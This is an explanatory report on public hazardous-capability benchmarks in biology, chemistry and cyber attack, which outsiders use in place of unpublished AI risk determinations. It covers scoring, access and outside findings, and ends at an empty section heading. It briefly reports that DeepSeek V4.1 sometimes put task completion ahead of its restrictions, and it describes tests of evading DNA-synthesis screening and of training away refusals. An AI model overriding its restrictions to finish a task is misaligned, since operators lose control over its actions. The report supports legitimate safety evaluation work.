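# Public tests of hazardous knowledge as substitutes for unpublished AI risk determinations

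## Why are public tests used to judge models with no published risk determination?

Public tests of hazardous knowledge are sets of questions or tasks, with an openly described method, that probe what an AI model knows about subjects such as virology, toxic chemistry and breaking into computers. Researchers, companies and government institutes use them to estimate how much a model could help someone who wanted to do serious damage. The tests are proxies because they measure something close to that help rather than the help itself. When some AI developers release a model, they state whether it has reached a level of ability that they regard as dangerous. Others release capable models and publish no such statement. Outsiders who want to know whether those models have reached a dangerous level then have to judge from what they can measure, and public tests are often the only tools they have.

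On 24 April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its 1.6 trillion trained parameters and run it. The model card, the short document that accompanies a release, describes the architecture, licence, intended uses and sources of the training data (DeepSeek, 2026), but it contains no evaluation of biological, chemical or cyber hazards. The evaluation chapter of the company's longer technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives scores for mathematics, programming, long documents, web search and office work in Chinese, but it includes no hazard tests either.

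The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the model the same month. One of the nine benchmarks in CAISI (2026) bears directly on hazards. It consists of 285 difficult "capture the flag" exercises, which are security puzzles that hackers train on. CAISI estimated from a subset that V4 Pro would solve 32% of them, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%. The science benchmarks covered general physics, chemistry and biology, not pathogens or weapons. CAISI concluded that the model trailed the frontier by about eight months. It did not say whether a model that solves 32% of such exercises is dangerous, and DeepSeek's model card contains no standard for judging that score.

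### Frameworks, thresholds and determinations

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes frameworks as nested if-then commitments. If a model crosses a defined level of ability in some field, called a threshold, the developer applies safeguards it chose beforehand. These range from restricting access to verified users to withholding a model from public release, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of its cyber abilities. Safety frameworks became established after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in only nine of twelve published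 policies in 2025.

AI developers' risk thresholds, where they exist, are similar. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, compared thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The lower thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all concerned a model that could meaningfully help people with few resources and a moderate scientific background. The higher thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI concerned help to well-resourced experts.

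A threshold determination is the developer's published statement on whether a particular model has reached such a level. A statement that the developer cannot rule this out also counts, because the public learns from it which safeguards apply and why. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not claim that the model had reached its lower CBRN threshold, but it switched on the safeguards tied to that threshold because it could no longer clearly rule this out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records such announcements by several developers during 2025.

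Every threshold of this kind also depends on two ideas, uplift and a threat model. Uplift is how much more successful a person is at a task with a model than with only textbooks, search engines and other available resources. A threat model describes who might cause the harm, by which steps and with what resources. The same model can give a beginner a great deal of uplift and a trained virologist none, so a threshold that doesn't specify the person is hard to test against. Zhang finds that developers often leave this vague, and proposes six attributes that an evaluator should specify before testing starts: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time.

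### What a missing determination can mean

The phrase "no published determination" covers different situations. The developer may never have tested the model for hazards, or may have tested it and kept the results private. It may have published scores without saying what level of risk they indicate, or a verdict without the supporting scores and methods.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a company skipped a test or ran it without publishing the results. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that the system card for DeepSeek's V3.2, an earlier model released in December 2025, did not mention any safety testing before release. He conceded that the company might have done the testing and chosen not to share it. Meta reported that it had run CBRN and explosives evaluations on its Llama 4 models but, as Ho and Berg note, gave no details except that they included red teaming,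 in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model. In a draft of its risk framework, xAI wrote that it had "examined utilizing" four biological tests, which leaves open whether it used them.

The value of an outsider's score depends on whether the developer tested the model privately. If it didn't, the score may be the first measurement of the hazard. If it ran a thorough evaluation, with unpublished questions and expert graders, the outsider is using weaker tools to measure what the company already knows, and the public score could be reassuring even when the private one is alarming.

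When a developer publishes test scores without a risk determination, outsiders have to interpret the scores themselves. xAI's November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1 seems to come close to this case. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the card contains results for abilities with both legitimate and harmful uses, places the model roughly level with Grok 4 and other leading models, and mentions stronger filters for chemical and biological information. This comparison does not show whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, since all of the models could be above it or all below it.

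When a developer publishes a risk determination without the evidence behind it, a public test becomes a check on that conclusion. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that reviewers who applied STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, found no model report that satisfied it. Ho and Berg complain that they had to take even the most forthcoming companies largely on trust.

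### Who has published what

Their audit, dated June 2025, is the clearest early survey of disclosure. They went through the model cards of eight developers and credited a release if its developer reported biological risk evaluations and gave at least a line or two on methods and results. Anthropic easily met this low standard, reporting ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models and Google DeepMind five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of them multiple-choice. Meta supplied the bare statement about Llama 4. As far as the auditors knew, the other four developers, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had released no information on whether they had run such evaluations.

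That list is out of date. xAI no longer belonged on it by November 2025, because the Grok 4.1 card contains results of this kind and, according to The Decoder, mentions earlier xAI safety reports. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer outside the audit, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model with a technical report in the summer of 2026.

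| Developer | In the June 2025 audit | Later release | What the developer published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | No information on biological evaluations | Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Model card with results on biology, chemistry and cyber, as The Decoder reported |
| DeepSeek | No information on biological evaluations | V4 Pro, April 2026 | Model card without a hazard evaluation |
| Moonshot AI | Not among the eight | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Technical report alongside the weights, as TechInformed reported |

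The audit is too old to show what Alibaba or Mistral have published with their newer models, so it cannot support a claim that those companies are still silent. The V4 Pro card also does not cover every later DeepSeek model. The company has since released V4.1, which Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety firm, assessed independently. In the state-run Global Times article *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, the firm reported substantial safety improvements over earlier versions, but also said that in some cases the model put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it. These findings describe the model's behaviour and do not measure how much it knows about pathogens.

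Outside testing is patchy as well. Before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly assessed only the model's cyber abilities, leaving out areas such as biology. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) placed it well below the best American models and above GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in cyber tasks the month before.

### Why outsiders reach for public tests

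Public tests are used mainly because they let outsiders compare models. Ho and Berg point out that benchmarks with fixed questions and automatic grading are the only evaluations that allow easy numerical comparison across companies and over time. They judged OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4. Outsiders can run both models on the same public questions, but they could not say how o4-mini would have done on Anthropic's private trial of bioweapons planning.

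Who chooses the test also matters. A developer that finds a dangerous ability faces delay and expense, so it has some reason not to look too hard. The choice of tests can shift a result even without bad faith. On the general benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On the suite CAISI had committed to before seeing results, it performed more like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. These comparisons did not concern weapons, but developers have the same freedom to choose tests of weapons knowledge.

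Public tests also suit people without special access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that when an evaluator can use only the commercial product, refusals and filters may hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave too few runs for reliable statistics. Invited evaluators often fare only somewhat better. For example, the UK institute and Apollo, a private evaluation group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

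Open weights remove most of these obstacles. An outsider with enough computing power, including a rival company, can run the model as often as necessary and train away its refusals. Zhang recounts that when OpenAI prepared its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, it used an unpublished test of practical laboratory knowledge, on which leading models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably. Open weights also make a prompt assessment important, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied, or watch what they do with them. An assessment that arrives a month after release is too late to stop that release, though it can still inform defenders and the next release.

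### What the rules require

Legislators have begun to demand disclosure. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to share how they govern and reduce risk, and the EU's AI Act requires documentation and transparency. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this threshold as a stand-in for capability. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues observe that the Code does not specify what that means in practice.

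These rules leave gaps. The amount of computation measures the size of a training run, not what the model learned from it, so a model just below the threshold avoids the automatic presumption no matter how much virology it has learned. A code binds only the companies that sign it. A company can also describe how it manages risk without publishing a determination for each model and the evidence behind it. In Zhang's reading, governments have so far mostly enforced transparency and have prescribed few specific technical measures for weapons and cyber risks.

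### From a score to a threshold

An outsider who starts from a public test score has to supply the reasoning that a risk determination would have contained. Suppose a museum wants to know whether a chatbot would enable an untrained person to repair a grandfather clock. If the museum learns that the chatbot answered 85% of a quiz on clock mechanisms correctly, it still needs many steps of reasoning to reach an answer.

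The museum can infer a capability from the score only if it assumes that the chatbot had not memorised the quiz and that it tried to answer every question. The capability is that the chatbot can give a lot of correct information about clocks. To infer uplift, the museum must also ask what the chatbot adds for somebody who already owns a repair manual, and whether beginners fail because they lack information. Perhaps they fail because their hands slip, which a quiz cannot measure. Finally, the museum must judge whether the uplift meets the threshold. That judgement depends on details it should have written down beforehand: which untrained person, with which tools and how many weekends, and whether a rise from one successful repair in twenty to two in twenty counts as enabling.

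People infer risk from biology and cyber-attack scores in the same way, but specialists disagree about whether high or low scores are more reliable evidence. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Ho and Berg take nearly the opposite view of public biology benchmarks, saying that a poor result is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a strong one is highly ambiguous. The two positions are compatible if they concern different assumptions. Treating a low score as reassuring assumes that the tester got the model's best effort, while treating a high score as alarming assumes that an attacker would lack the tested knowledge without the model.

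## What do the biology, chemistry and cyber tests ask, and how are they scored?

The same percentage can mean very different things on two of these tests. Human experts score about 60% on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) but average only 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), even though the virologists who took VCT answered questions in their own specialities. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the questions cover and how answers are scored.

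The tests cover textbook knowledge, troubleshooting and execution. Textbook knowledge means facts a person could look up. Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. Execution, which agentic tests measure, means using software tools to carry out a task with many steps.

### Textbook knowledge

WMDP is the main public test of hazardous textbook knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it with more than twenty universities, consultants and companies, according to the Center's web announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*. In the paper of the same name, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) write that they wanted a public measure because developers' hazard tests were private and covered only a few routes to harm. They also wanted to test unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses a body of knowledge rather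 than just declining to share it. Their unlearning method cut one small model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Each question has four options, one of them correct. The paper reports 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 412 on chemistry and 2,225 on cyber attack. The set that evaluators now download is smaller, with 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cyber attack. WMDP is the only test described here that covers chemistry, so outsiders have far less evidence about that field than about biology or cyber.

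The questions are based on threat models that list the stages of an attack in each field, and they cover problems an attacker might face at each stage. The number of questions per stage varies widely. In the larger version, 1,455 of the cyber questions, or 65%, concern finding flaws and preparing attacks, while 21 concern gathering information about a target. Nearly a third of the chemistry questions are general knowledge. A single percentage for cyber or chemistry is therefore a poor measure of performance on the stages with few questions.

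The questions are not themselves dangerous because they cover precursors, neighbours or components of hazardous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that experts considered too sensitive, then used them to check the public ones. Two open-weight models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This is reasonable evidence that the public questions track the withheld knowledge. But both sets test recall in the same format, so the similar scores do not show that a high-scoring model could guide anyone through a laboratory procedure.

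### Troubleshooting

LAB-Bench, published by Laurent and colleagues in 2024, is closer to laboratory work. *K-Bench* (2026), a later test of scientific agents, describes LAB-Bench as a collection of tasks on research literature, protocols, biological sequences and figures. In its ProtocolQA section, the model reads published instructions for a laboratory procedure, with an error added, and has to find what would make the experiment fail. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), human experts average 79% on ProtocolQA and 38% on BioLP-bench, a harder test of similar skills. Neither test is specific to viruses.

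Planted errors may not resemble scientists' real mistakes. *K-Bench* describes a 2026 alternative from the software company Benchling, whose researchers built questions from scientists' edits to published protocols. LAB-Bench's successor, LABBench2, has free-response tasks.

VCT is closer to the hazard. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* argues that exam-style questions miss much of what makes laboratory work succeed. Researchers have to interpret ambiguous results, often by eye, and decide what to do next. They rely on tacit knowledge, which is practical, hard to write down and picked up in "lab meetings and hallway conversations".

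SecureBio developed the original VCT's 322 questions with 57 virologists. Many come from problems the virologists had met in their own experiments, and the writers tried to make the questions hard to answer with a search engine. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. SecureBio included only methods that could serve both medicine and misuse, leaving out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. Cai points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the test measures only single-turn conversations. It cannot show how well a model would help a person over a week of failed attempts.

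The test has since changed. Reflection AI, an American developer, used a revision dated 24 July 2026 for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). This version has 279 questions, 107 text-only and 172 with images, down from the 322 that SecureBio was still describing when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. The report does not explain the reduction, which matters because removing ambiguous questions would tend to raise scores, while removing questions that every model gets right would lower them. Scores from the two versions should not be put on the same trend line until someone runs the same models on both.

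SecureBio has built two text-only tests on the same pattern. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions on practical work with a small group of pathogens that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse. HPCT is the troubleshooting test closest to the weapons thresholds in developers' safety frameworks, and is also one of the smallest.

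World-Class Biology (WCB) tests knowledge that, according to SecureBio, only a handful of leading experts have. It has 96 questions across 46 research scenarios, and the model answers in its own words. The subjects include designing experiments and drawing inferences from one species to another. WCB is therefore more relevant to how much a model could help an experienced scientist than to how much it could help a beginner.

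BioTIER, which often appears beside these tests in SecureBio's results, measures which requests a model refuses, not what it knows. It contains 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Even a model that knew little virology would pass all the harmless requests, and fail all the high-risk ones, if it attempted every request.

### Execution in biology

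An agentic test gives the model tools and examines what the model produces with them. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets three tasks that combine biology with programming. In Fragment Design, the agent plans pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join. Screening Evasion tests whether the agent could get an order past the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. In Liquid Handling Robot, the agent writes code for a machine that moves small volumes of liquid between containers.

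Each task comes in at most ten variations, with different sequences or slightly different instructions. The agents use a programming environment and biology software, and software checks their results against fixed criteria. For the robot task, for example, it checks whether the code runs in a simulator and moves the correct volumes. The three tasks correspond to steps on one possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence, but the authors acknowledge that the tasks don't cover the whole route. They also acknowledge that an agent can do most of the work by writing code. An agent that programs well therefore has an advantage that might not carry over to steps done by hand.

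The robot task is the only one the authors checked in a real laboratory. An OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote code for a robot, and a human assistant passed error messages back to the model until the code ran. The DNA assembled correctly in all three experiments, a better record than the model had in simulation. The authors suspect the model had not always checked its work in the simulator.

SecureBio's other agentic test, ABLE, examines whether a model can use specialised biological AI tools to redesign a protein. It has one planning task and eight execution tasks, with expert baselines for three of the nine.

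### Execution in cyber attack

Computer security suits agentic testing because software can often check whether an attack worked. *Cybench* (2024) uses "capture the flag" exercises, the same type of puzzle that CAISI used to test DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The agent has to break into a small, deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag.

*CVE-Bench* (2025) has 40 tasks, like Cybench, but uses real flaws in web applications instead of puzzles. The flaws come from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, and all have a severity score of at least 9.0 out of 10. Each task runs on an isolated copy of the vulnerable application and comes with a reference exploit, a working attack that shows the task is possible.

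A CVE-Bench score is hard to interpret without its prompt type and version number. The prompt makes a large difference to what the test measures, because the agent receives a description of the flaw in the "one-day" setting but has to find the flaw itself in the "zero-day" setting. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), version 2.0 corrected problems that auditors had found in the original evaluation design. Version 2.1.0 then made one criterion stricter, so the agent now has to run code on the server, not just upload a file of its choice. OpenAI was still reporting a result on version 1.0 in February 2026.

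Carnegie Mellon University's *ExploitBench* (2026) covers a single piece of software in more depth. As UK AISI / CAISI describe it, the test contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent starts with a known flaw and works through milestones that range from crashing the program to running any code it chooses. The milestones distinguish an agent that never reached the flaw from one that stopped one step short of full control, whereas a pass-or-fail test would give both a zero.

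### Who can see the questions

Anyone can download the questions or tasks in WMDP, ProtocolQA, Cybench, CVE-Bench and ExploitBench. An outsider can run them on a new model the day its weights are released, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the run or look for faulty questions.

SecureBio publishes descriptions, scoring rules and expert results for VCT, MBCT, HPCT and WCB, but shares the questions only on request. Reflection obtained dated releases of all four and tested its own model and twelve others on them. Liu and colleagues describe all three ABC-Bench tasks but withhold the prompt for Screening Evasion.

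Questions that anyone can download may end up in a model's training data, and they have to leave out the most sensitive material. Restricting access helps with both problems, but readers then have to rely on SecureBio and the evaluators it has admitted to judge whether the questions are sound. The restricted tests are still more open than a private evaluation, because their format and scoring rules are public.

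### How answers become scores

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions with four options each. A baking test in the same format might contain the question "Which gas makes bread dough rise?" with the options carbon dioxide, helium, nitrogen and oxygen. A model that knows nothing about baking would still get about 25% of such questions right by guessing.

It is possible to correct for this. If a model knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is:

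score = *p* + (1 − *p*)/4

Rearranging gives *p* = (score − 0.25)/0.75. For a score of 78%, this is 0.53/0.75, or about 71%. Out of 100 questions, the model answered about 71 without guessing and guessed on the other 29, getting about seven of those right. The same formula converts the experts' 60% on WMDP to about 47%.

The correction is valid only if the guesses are blind. If the model could always rule out two wrong options, half its guesses would be right, and a score of 78% would mean that it answered only 56% of the questions without guessing. The 71% is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate.

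VCT, MBCT and HPCT use exact-match scoring, which is much harsher because an answer gets credit only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A baking question in this format might be "Which of these could explain why a loaf came out dense and gummy?", with four options: the yeast was old, the oven was too cool, the baker cut the loaf while it was hot, and the mixing bowl was blue. The first three are correct. Someone who selects only the first two gets no credit, the same score as someone who selects the blue bowl.

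Random guessing rarely earns the point. With *k* statements there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 ways to select at least one, and only one of these selections is right. A random selection therefore succeeds with probability 1/15 (6.7%) for four statements and 1/1,023 (0.1%) for ten. But a test-taker who is sure about three of four statements and guesses on the fourth will get the point half the time, so the simple correction for guessing does not apply.

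Exact-match scoring can also give low scores to people who know most of the material. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get 66% of four-statement questions right but only 35% of ten-statement questions. The virologists' average of 22% on VCT is therefore compatible with judging most statements correctly, since on seven-statement questions it would correspond to getting about 81% of the individual statements right.

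Small technical choices can also affect scores. For WMDP questions, Li and colleagues took whichever of the four letters the model rated most probable instead of having it write an answer, so it could not refuse. Reflection had models write their selections for the SecureBio tests, and some copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers. The scoring software treated those answers as missing until Reflection removed the symbol.

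WCB answers are free-form, so experts wrote a rubric for each question that lists what a correct answer must contain and which errors disqualify it. Reflection had three language models grade the answers against the rubrics and accepted the majority verdict. It was also testing those three models in the same round of evaluations, so the graders were not independent of the models being tested.

Scores on agentic tests depend on whether incomplete work gets partial credit. Suppose a bread-machine program gets the ingredients, temperature and baking time right but leaves out the kneading. It might score 75% with partial credit, but it would score zero under an all-or-nothing rule. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit on all three ABC-Bench tasks, whereas Reflection required a Fragment Design answer to pass all four of its checks. The two reports' Fragment Design results are therefore not comparable,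 even though the task has the same name in both.

Scores also depend on how many attempts are counted. Reflection's model, Beam, passed Fragment Design in 82% of its completed attempts, but it solved all ten sequences at least once in three tries. *ExploitBench* compares several cyber tests whose rules range from allowing a single attempt to counting a success in any of 30. The score that counts any success is the relevant one for an attacker who can tell which attempt worked. A hacker usually can, but someone assembling DNA may not find out until much later.

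Refusals also affect the score. If a model declines 40 of 100 baking questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right, its raw score, which counts refusals as wrong, is 45%, and its refusal-corrected score, which excludes them, is 75%. Liu and colleagues exclude refused attempts from their averages, while Reflection counts them as wrong on VCT, MBCT and HPCT.

### What the expert scores represent

An expert reference score depends on who took the test and under what conditions. The virologists who scored 22.1% on VCT could use the internet and answered only questions in their own fields that they had not written or reviewed. On the text-only part of the revised test, the expert score is 21.1%.

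SecureBio reports that, on its later tests, scores of 33% on MBCT and 31% on HPCT exceed the median expert's score and 14% on WCB exceeds the mean, so these figures are not themselves averages. Experts again often answered only the questions that suited them, and one specialist answered just two WCB questions. Comparing these figures with a model's score on a whole test therefore mixes different sets of questions. A fairer method is to compare the model with each expert on the questions that the expert answered, which is how the VCT team calculated the percentage of virologists that a model outperformed.

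For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each and could not use AI. Between nine and thirteen people attempted each task. Average scores, out of 1, were 0.33 on Fragment Design, 0.22 on Screening Evasion and 0.20 on the robot task. Some of the errors were programming mistakes, and Liu and colleagues think the scores may understate what experts can do, since biologists normally design DNA fragments with dedicated software or by hand instead of writing a program.

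None of these reference groups resembles the less-trained people covered by developers' lower weapons thresholds, and the tests do not show how such people would score, alone or with a model's help.

In the table, a dash means that the works discussed above give no expert score.

| Test | Content | Size | Scoring | Expert reference score | Access to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Textbook knowledge of biology, chemistry and cyber attack | 3,668 questions (4,157 in the paper) | One correct option of four | 60% | Open download |
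| ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting of laboratory protocols | One part of LAB-Bench | Multiple choice | 79% | Open download |
| VCT | Troubleshooting in virology | 322 questions; 279 since July 2026 | Exact match, 4–10 statements | 22.1% (original version) | On request |
| MBCT | Troubleshooting in general molecular biology | 200 questions | Exact match, 4–10 statements | Median below 33% | On request |
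| HPCT | Troubleshooting with high-concern pathogens | 100 questions | Exact match | Median below 31% | On request |
| WCB | Rare expert knowledge and reasoning | 96 questions | Written answers, graded by rubric | Mean below 14% | On request |
| ABC-Bench | Execution of DNA design and laboratory automation | 3 tasks, up to 10 variations each | Partial credit in the original paper | 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1 | One prompt withheld |
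| Cybench | Execution of hacking exercises | 40 tasks | Retrieval of the flag | – | Open download |
| CVE-Bench | Execution of attacks on web applications | 40 real flaws | Success of the attack | – | Open download |
| ExploitBench | Execution of attacks on a browser engine | 41 real flaws | Milestones reached | – | Open download |

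## What have outside testers found in biology and chemistry?

By mid-2025, even small open-weight models outscored human specialists on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, though few matched them at finding errors in laboratory procedures. A 2026 comparison of 13 open-weight models found scores far above the expert reference on practical work with dangerous pathogens. Testers agree much less about which model is most capable, because the ranking changes from test to test.

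### The Shanghai comparison of 2025

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, ran one of the broader early comparisons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) tested 18 models from seven developers, all available by 10 July 2025. Three of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 21 sets of scores. The models are now more than a year old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the laboratory published them in full and readers can check its conclusions against them.

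The laboratory sorted models into three zones. Green-zone models are suitable for routine release with monitoring, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red-zone models should not be developed or deployed further until the risk comes down. To place models in biology and chemistry, the laboratory tested textbook knowledge with WMDP and troubleshooting with ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench. BioLP-bench has 800 cases in which the model must find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail, while ignoring harmless changes. On all three tests, the models answered each question once, without tools.

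The table gives the percentages for eight of the models.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 60.5 | 43.3 | 79.0 | 38.4 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 87.7 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 45.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no reasoning (Anthropic) | 83.0 | 64.7 | 63.9 | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning (Anthropic) | 87.1 | 75.3 | 73.2 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 85.2 | 79.4 | 69.4 | 37.0 |
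| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.3 | 78.9 | 76.9 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 85.1 | 69.4 | 45.4 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 71.6 | 53.2 | 46.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 73.5 | 53.7 | 19.4 | 8.9 |

Every model, including those with only seven or eight billion parameters, beat the experts on both parts of WMDP. However, the expert scores are a weak baseline because they come from two specialists who worked without outside resources.

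Qwen 2.5 7B scored 13 points above the experts on hazardous biology but only 19.4% on ProtocolQA. Random guessing would score about the same if the questions have five options, as the laboratory's printed example does. A model can therefore recall more of the WMDP material than a specialist and still be unable to find the error in a written procedure, even when the correct answer is one of the options.

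On the troubleshooting tests, the models scored much closer to the experts or well below them. Only o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet exceeded the expert score on BioLP-bench. No model did on ProtocolQA, though DeepSeek-R1 fell only 2.1 points short. The laboratory's percentages are consistent with a 108-question test, so that gap is about two questions, too few to show that the experts were better.

Shanghai AI Lab concluded that it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and that firmer claims would need detailed threat modelling. The scores support this limited conclusion, because a test that puts every model above the experts cannot rule out the yellow zone for any of them. The commentary beside the scores goes further and treats the WMDP results as a sign that models lower barriers for attackers of every skill level. The experiment did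 not measure this, since no person used a model to carry out a task.

### How much reasoning changed the scores

In paired runs, letting the models reason before they answered raised their scores much more on ProtocolQA than on WMDP biology. On ProtocolQA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 63.0% to 73.2%, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B from 46.3% to 63.0%, and the smaller Qwen 3 8B from 29.6% to 52.8%. On WMDP biology, the same three models gained between 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points.

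This makes sense if the biology questions mostly test recall of facts, while ProtocolQA requires a model to work through what would happen at each step. It also means a tester who runs a model with reasoning switched off will get nearly the right WMDP biology score but may badly underestimate the model's ability to troubleshoot. WMDP chemistry falls in between, with gains of 3.0 to 7.1 points, perhaps because more of its questions need a calculation or a chain of inferences.

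The laboratory also measured how often models refused requests they ought to turn down. On SOSBench, a set of 600 requests about infectious and parasitic diseases, DeepSeek-V3 refused 12.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning refused 95.6%, although their WMDP biology scores were less than three points apart. How much a model knows about biology is therefore a poor guide to how often it will refuse to share that knowledge.

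### Follow-up since 2025

In February 2026 the Shanghai laboratory published version 1.5 of the same report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The laboratory examined 13 newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and updated its results on cyber attack, persuasion, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. It did not update its biology and chemistry results, so those findings are older than the date on the cover suggests.

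Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, has tried to do this kind of testing regularly. It announced its monitoring platform in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, and the platform's first report covered the third quarter of 2025. The platform tests models from 15 developers in four areas, two of which are biological and chemical risks. Concordia argued that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, while one-off outside tests don't track changes over time. Repeating tests under fixed conditions would track those changes, provided that the tests can still distinguish between models.

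Concordia's results are not fully independent of the others discussed here. Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory jointly wrote the risk framework behind the laboratory's report, so agreement between their conclusions could partly reflect shared assumptions about what to measure. Concordia has also worked with the developer Z.ai. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has five authors from Concordia and three from Z.ai. These ties don't show that the platform's scores are biased, but they are relevant when the platform is cited as an outside check on Z.ai's models.

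Government testers have published little on biology for the recent Chinese models. The official assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 left out hazardous biology and chemistry, as did CAISI's earlier assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking. That assessment compared the model with American ones on cyber and software engineering tasks and measured its censorship in several languages. The institutes may have run biology tests and kept the results private, since details of which hazardous tasks a freely available model can do would themselves be sensitive. The public evidence on these models comes from smaller organisations and from competitors.

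SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found that the model trailed two leading American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, by a few months in biology and cyber attack. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received ("dual-use" means useful for both legitimate research and harm). The refusal finding is easier to interpret than the lag, which depends on the tasks and the older models the tester chooses for comparison. A model can be a few months behind on one biology test and level on another.

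The single-author *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) illustrates a different difficulty. It tested the model's dual-use knowledge, among other things, in two set-ups that differed in several ways at once. In one, Moonshot hosted the model with reasoning on and its own content filter active. In the other, another company hosted the official weights with reasoning off and no such filter.

The host, the filter and the reasoning setting all changed at once, so any of them could explain a difference between the two sets of results. The audit also did not test Kimi K3 with reasoning on and no filter, which is the combination that matters most for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads the weights can run it that way. The Shanghai results suggest that switching reasoning off would lower scores most on troubleshooting, which concerns biosecurity specialists more than recall does.

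### Reflection's test of 13 open-weight models

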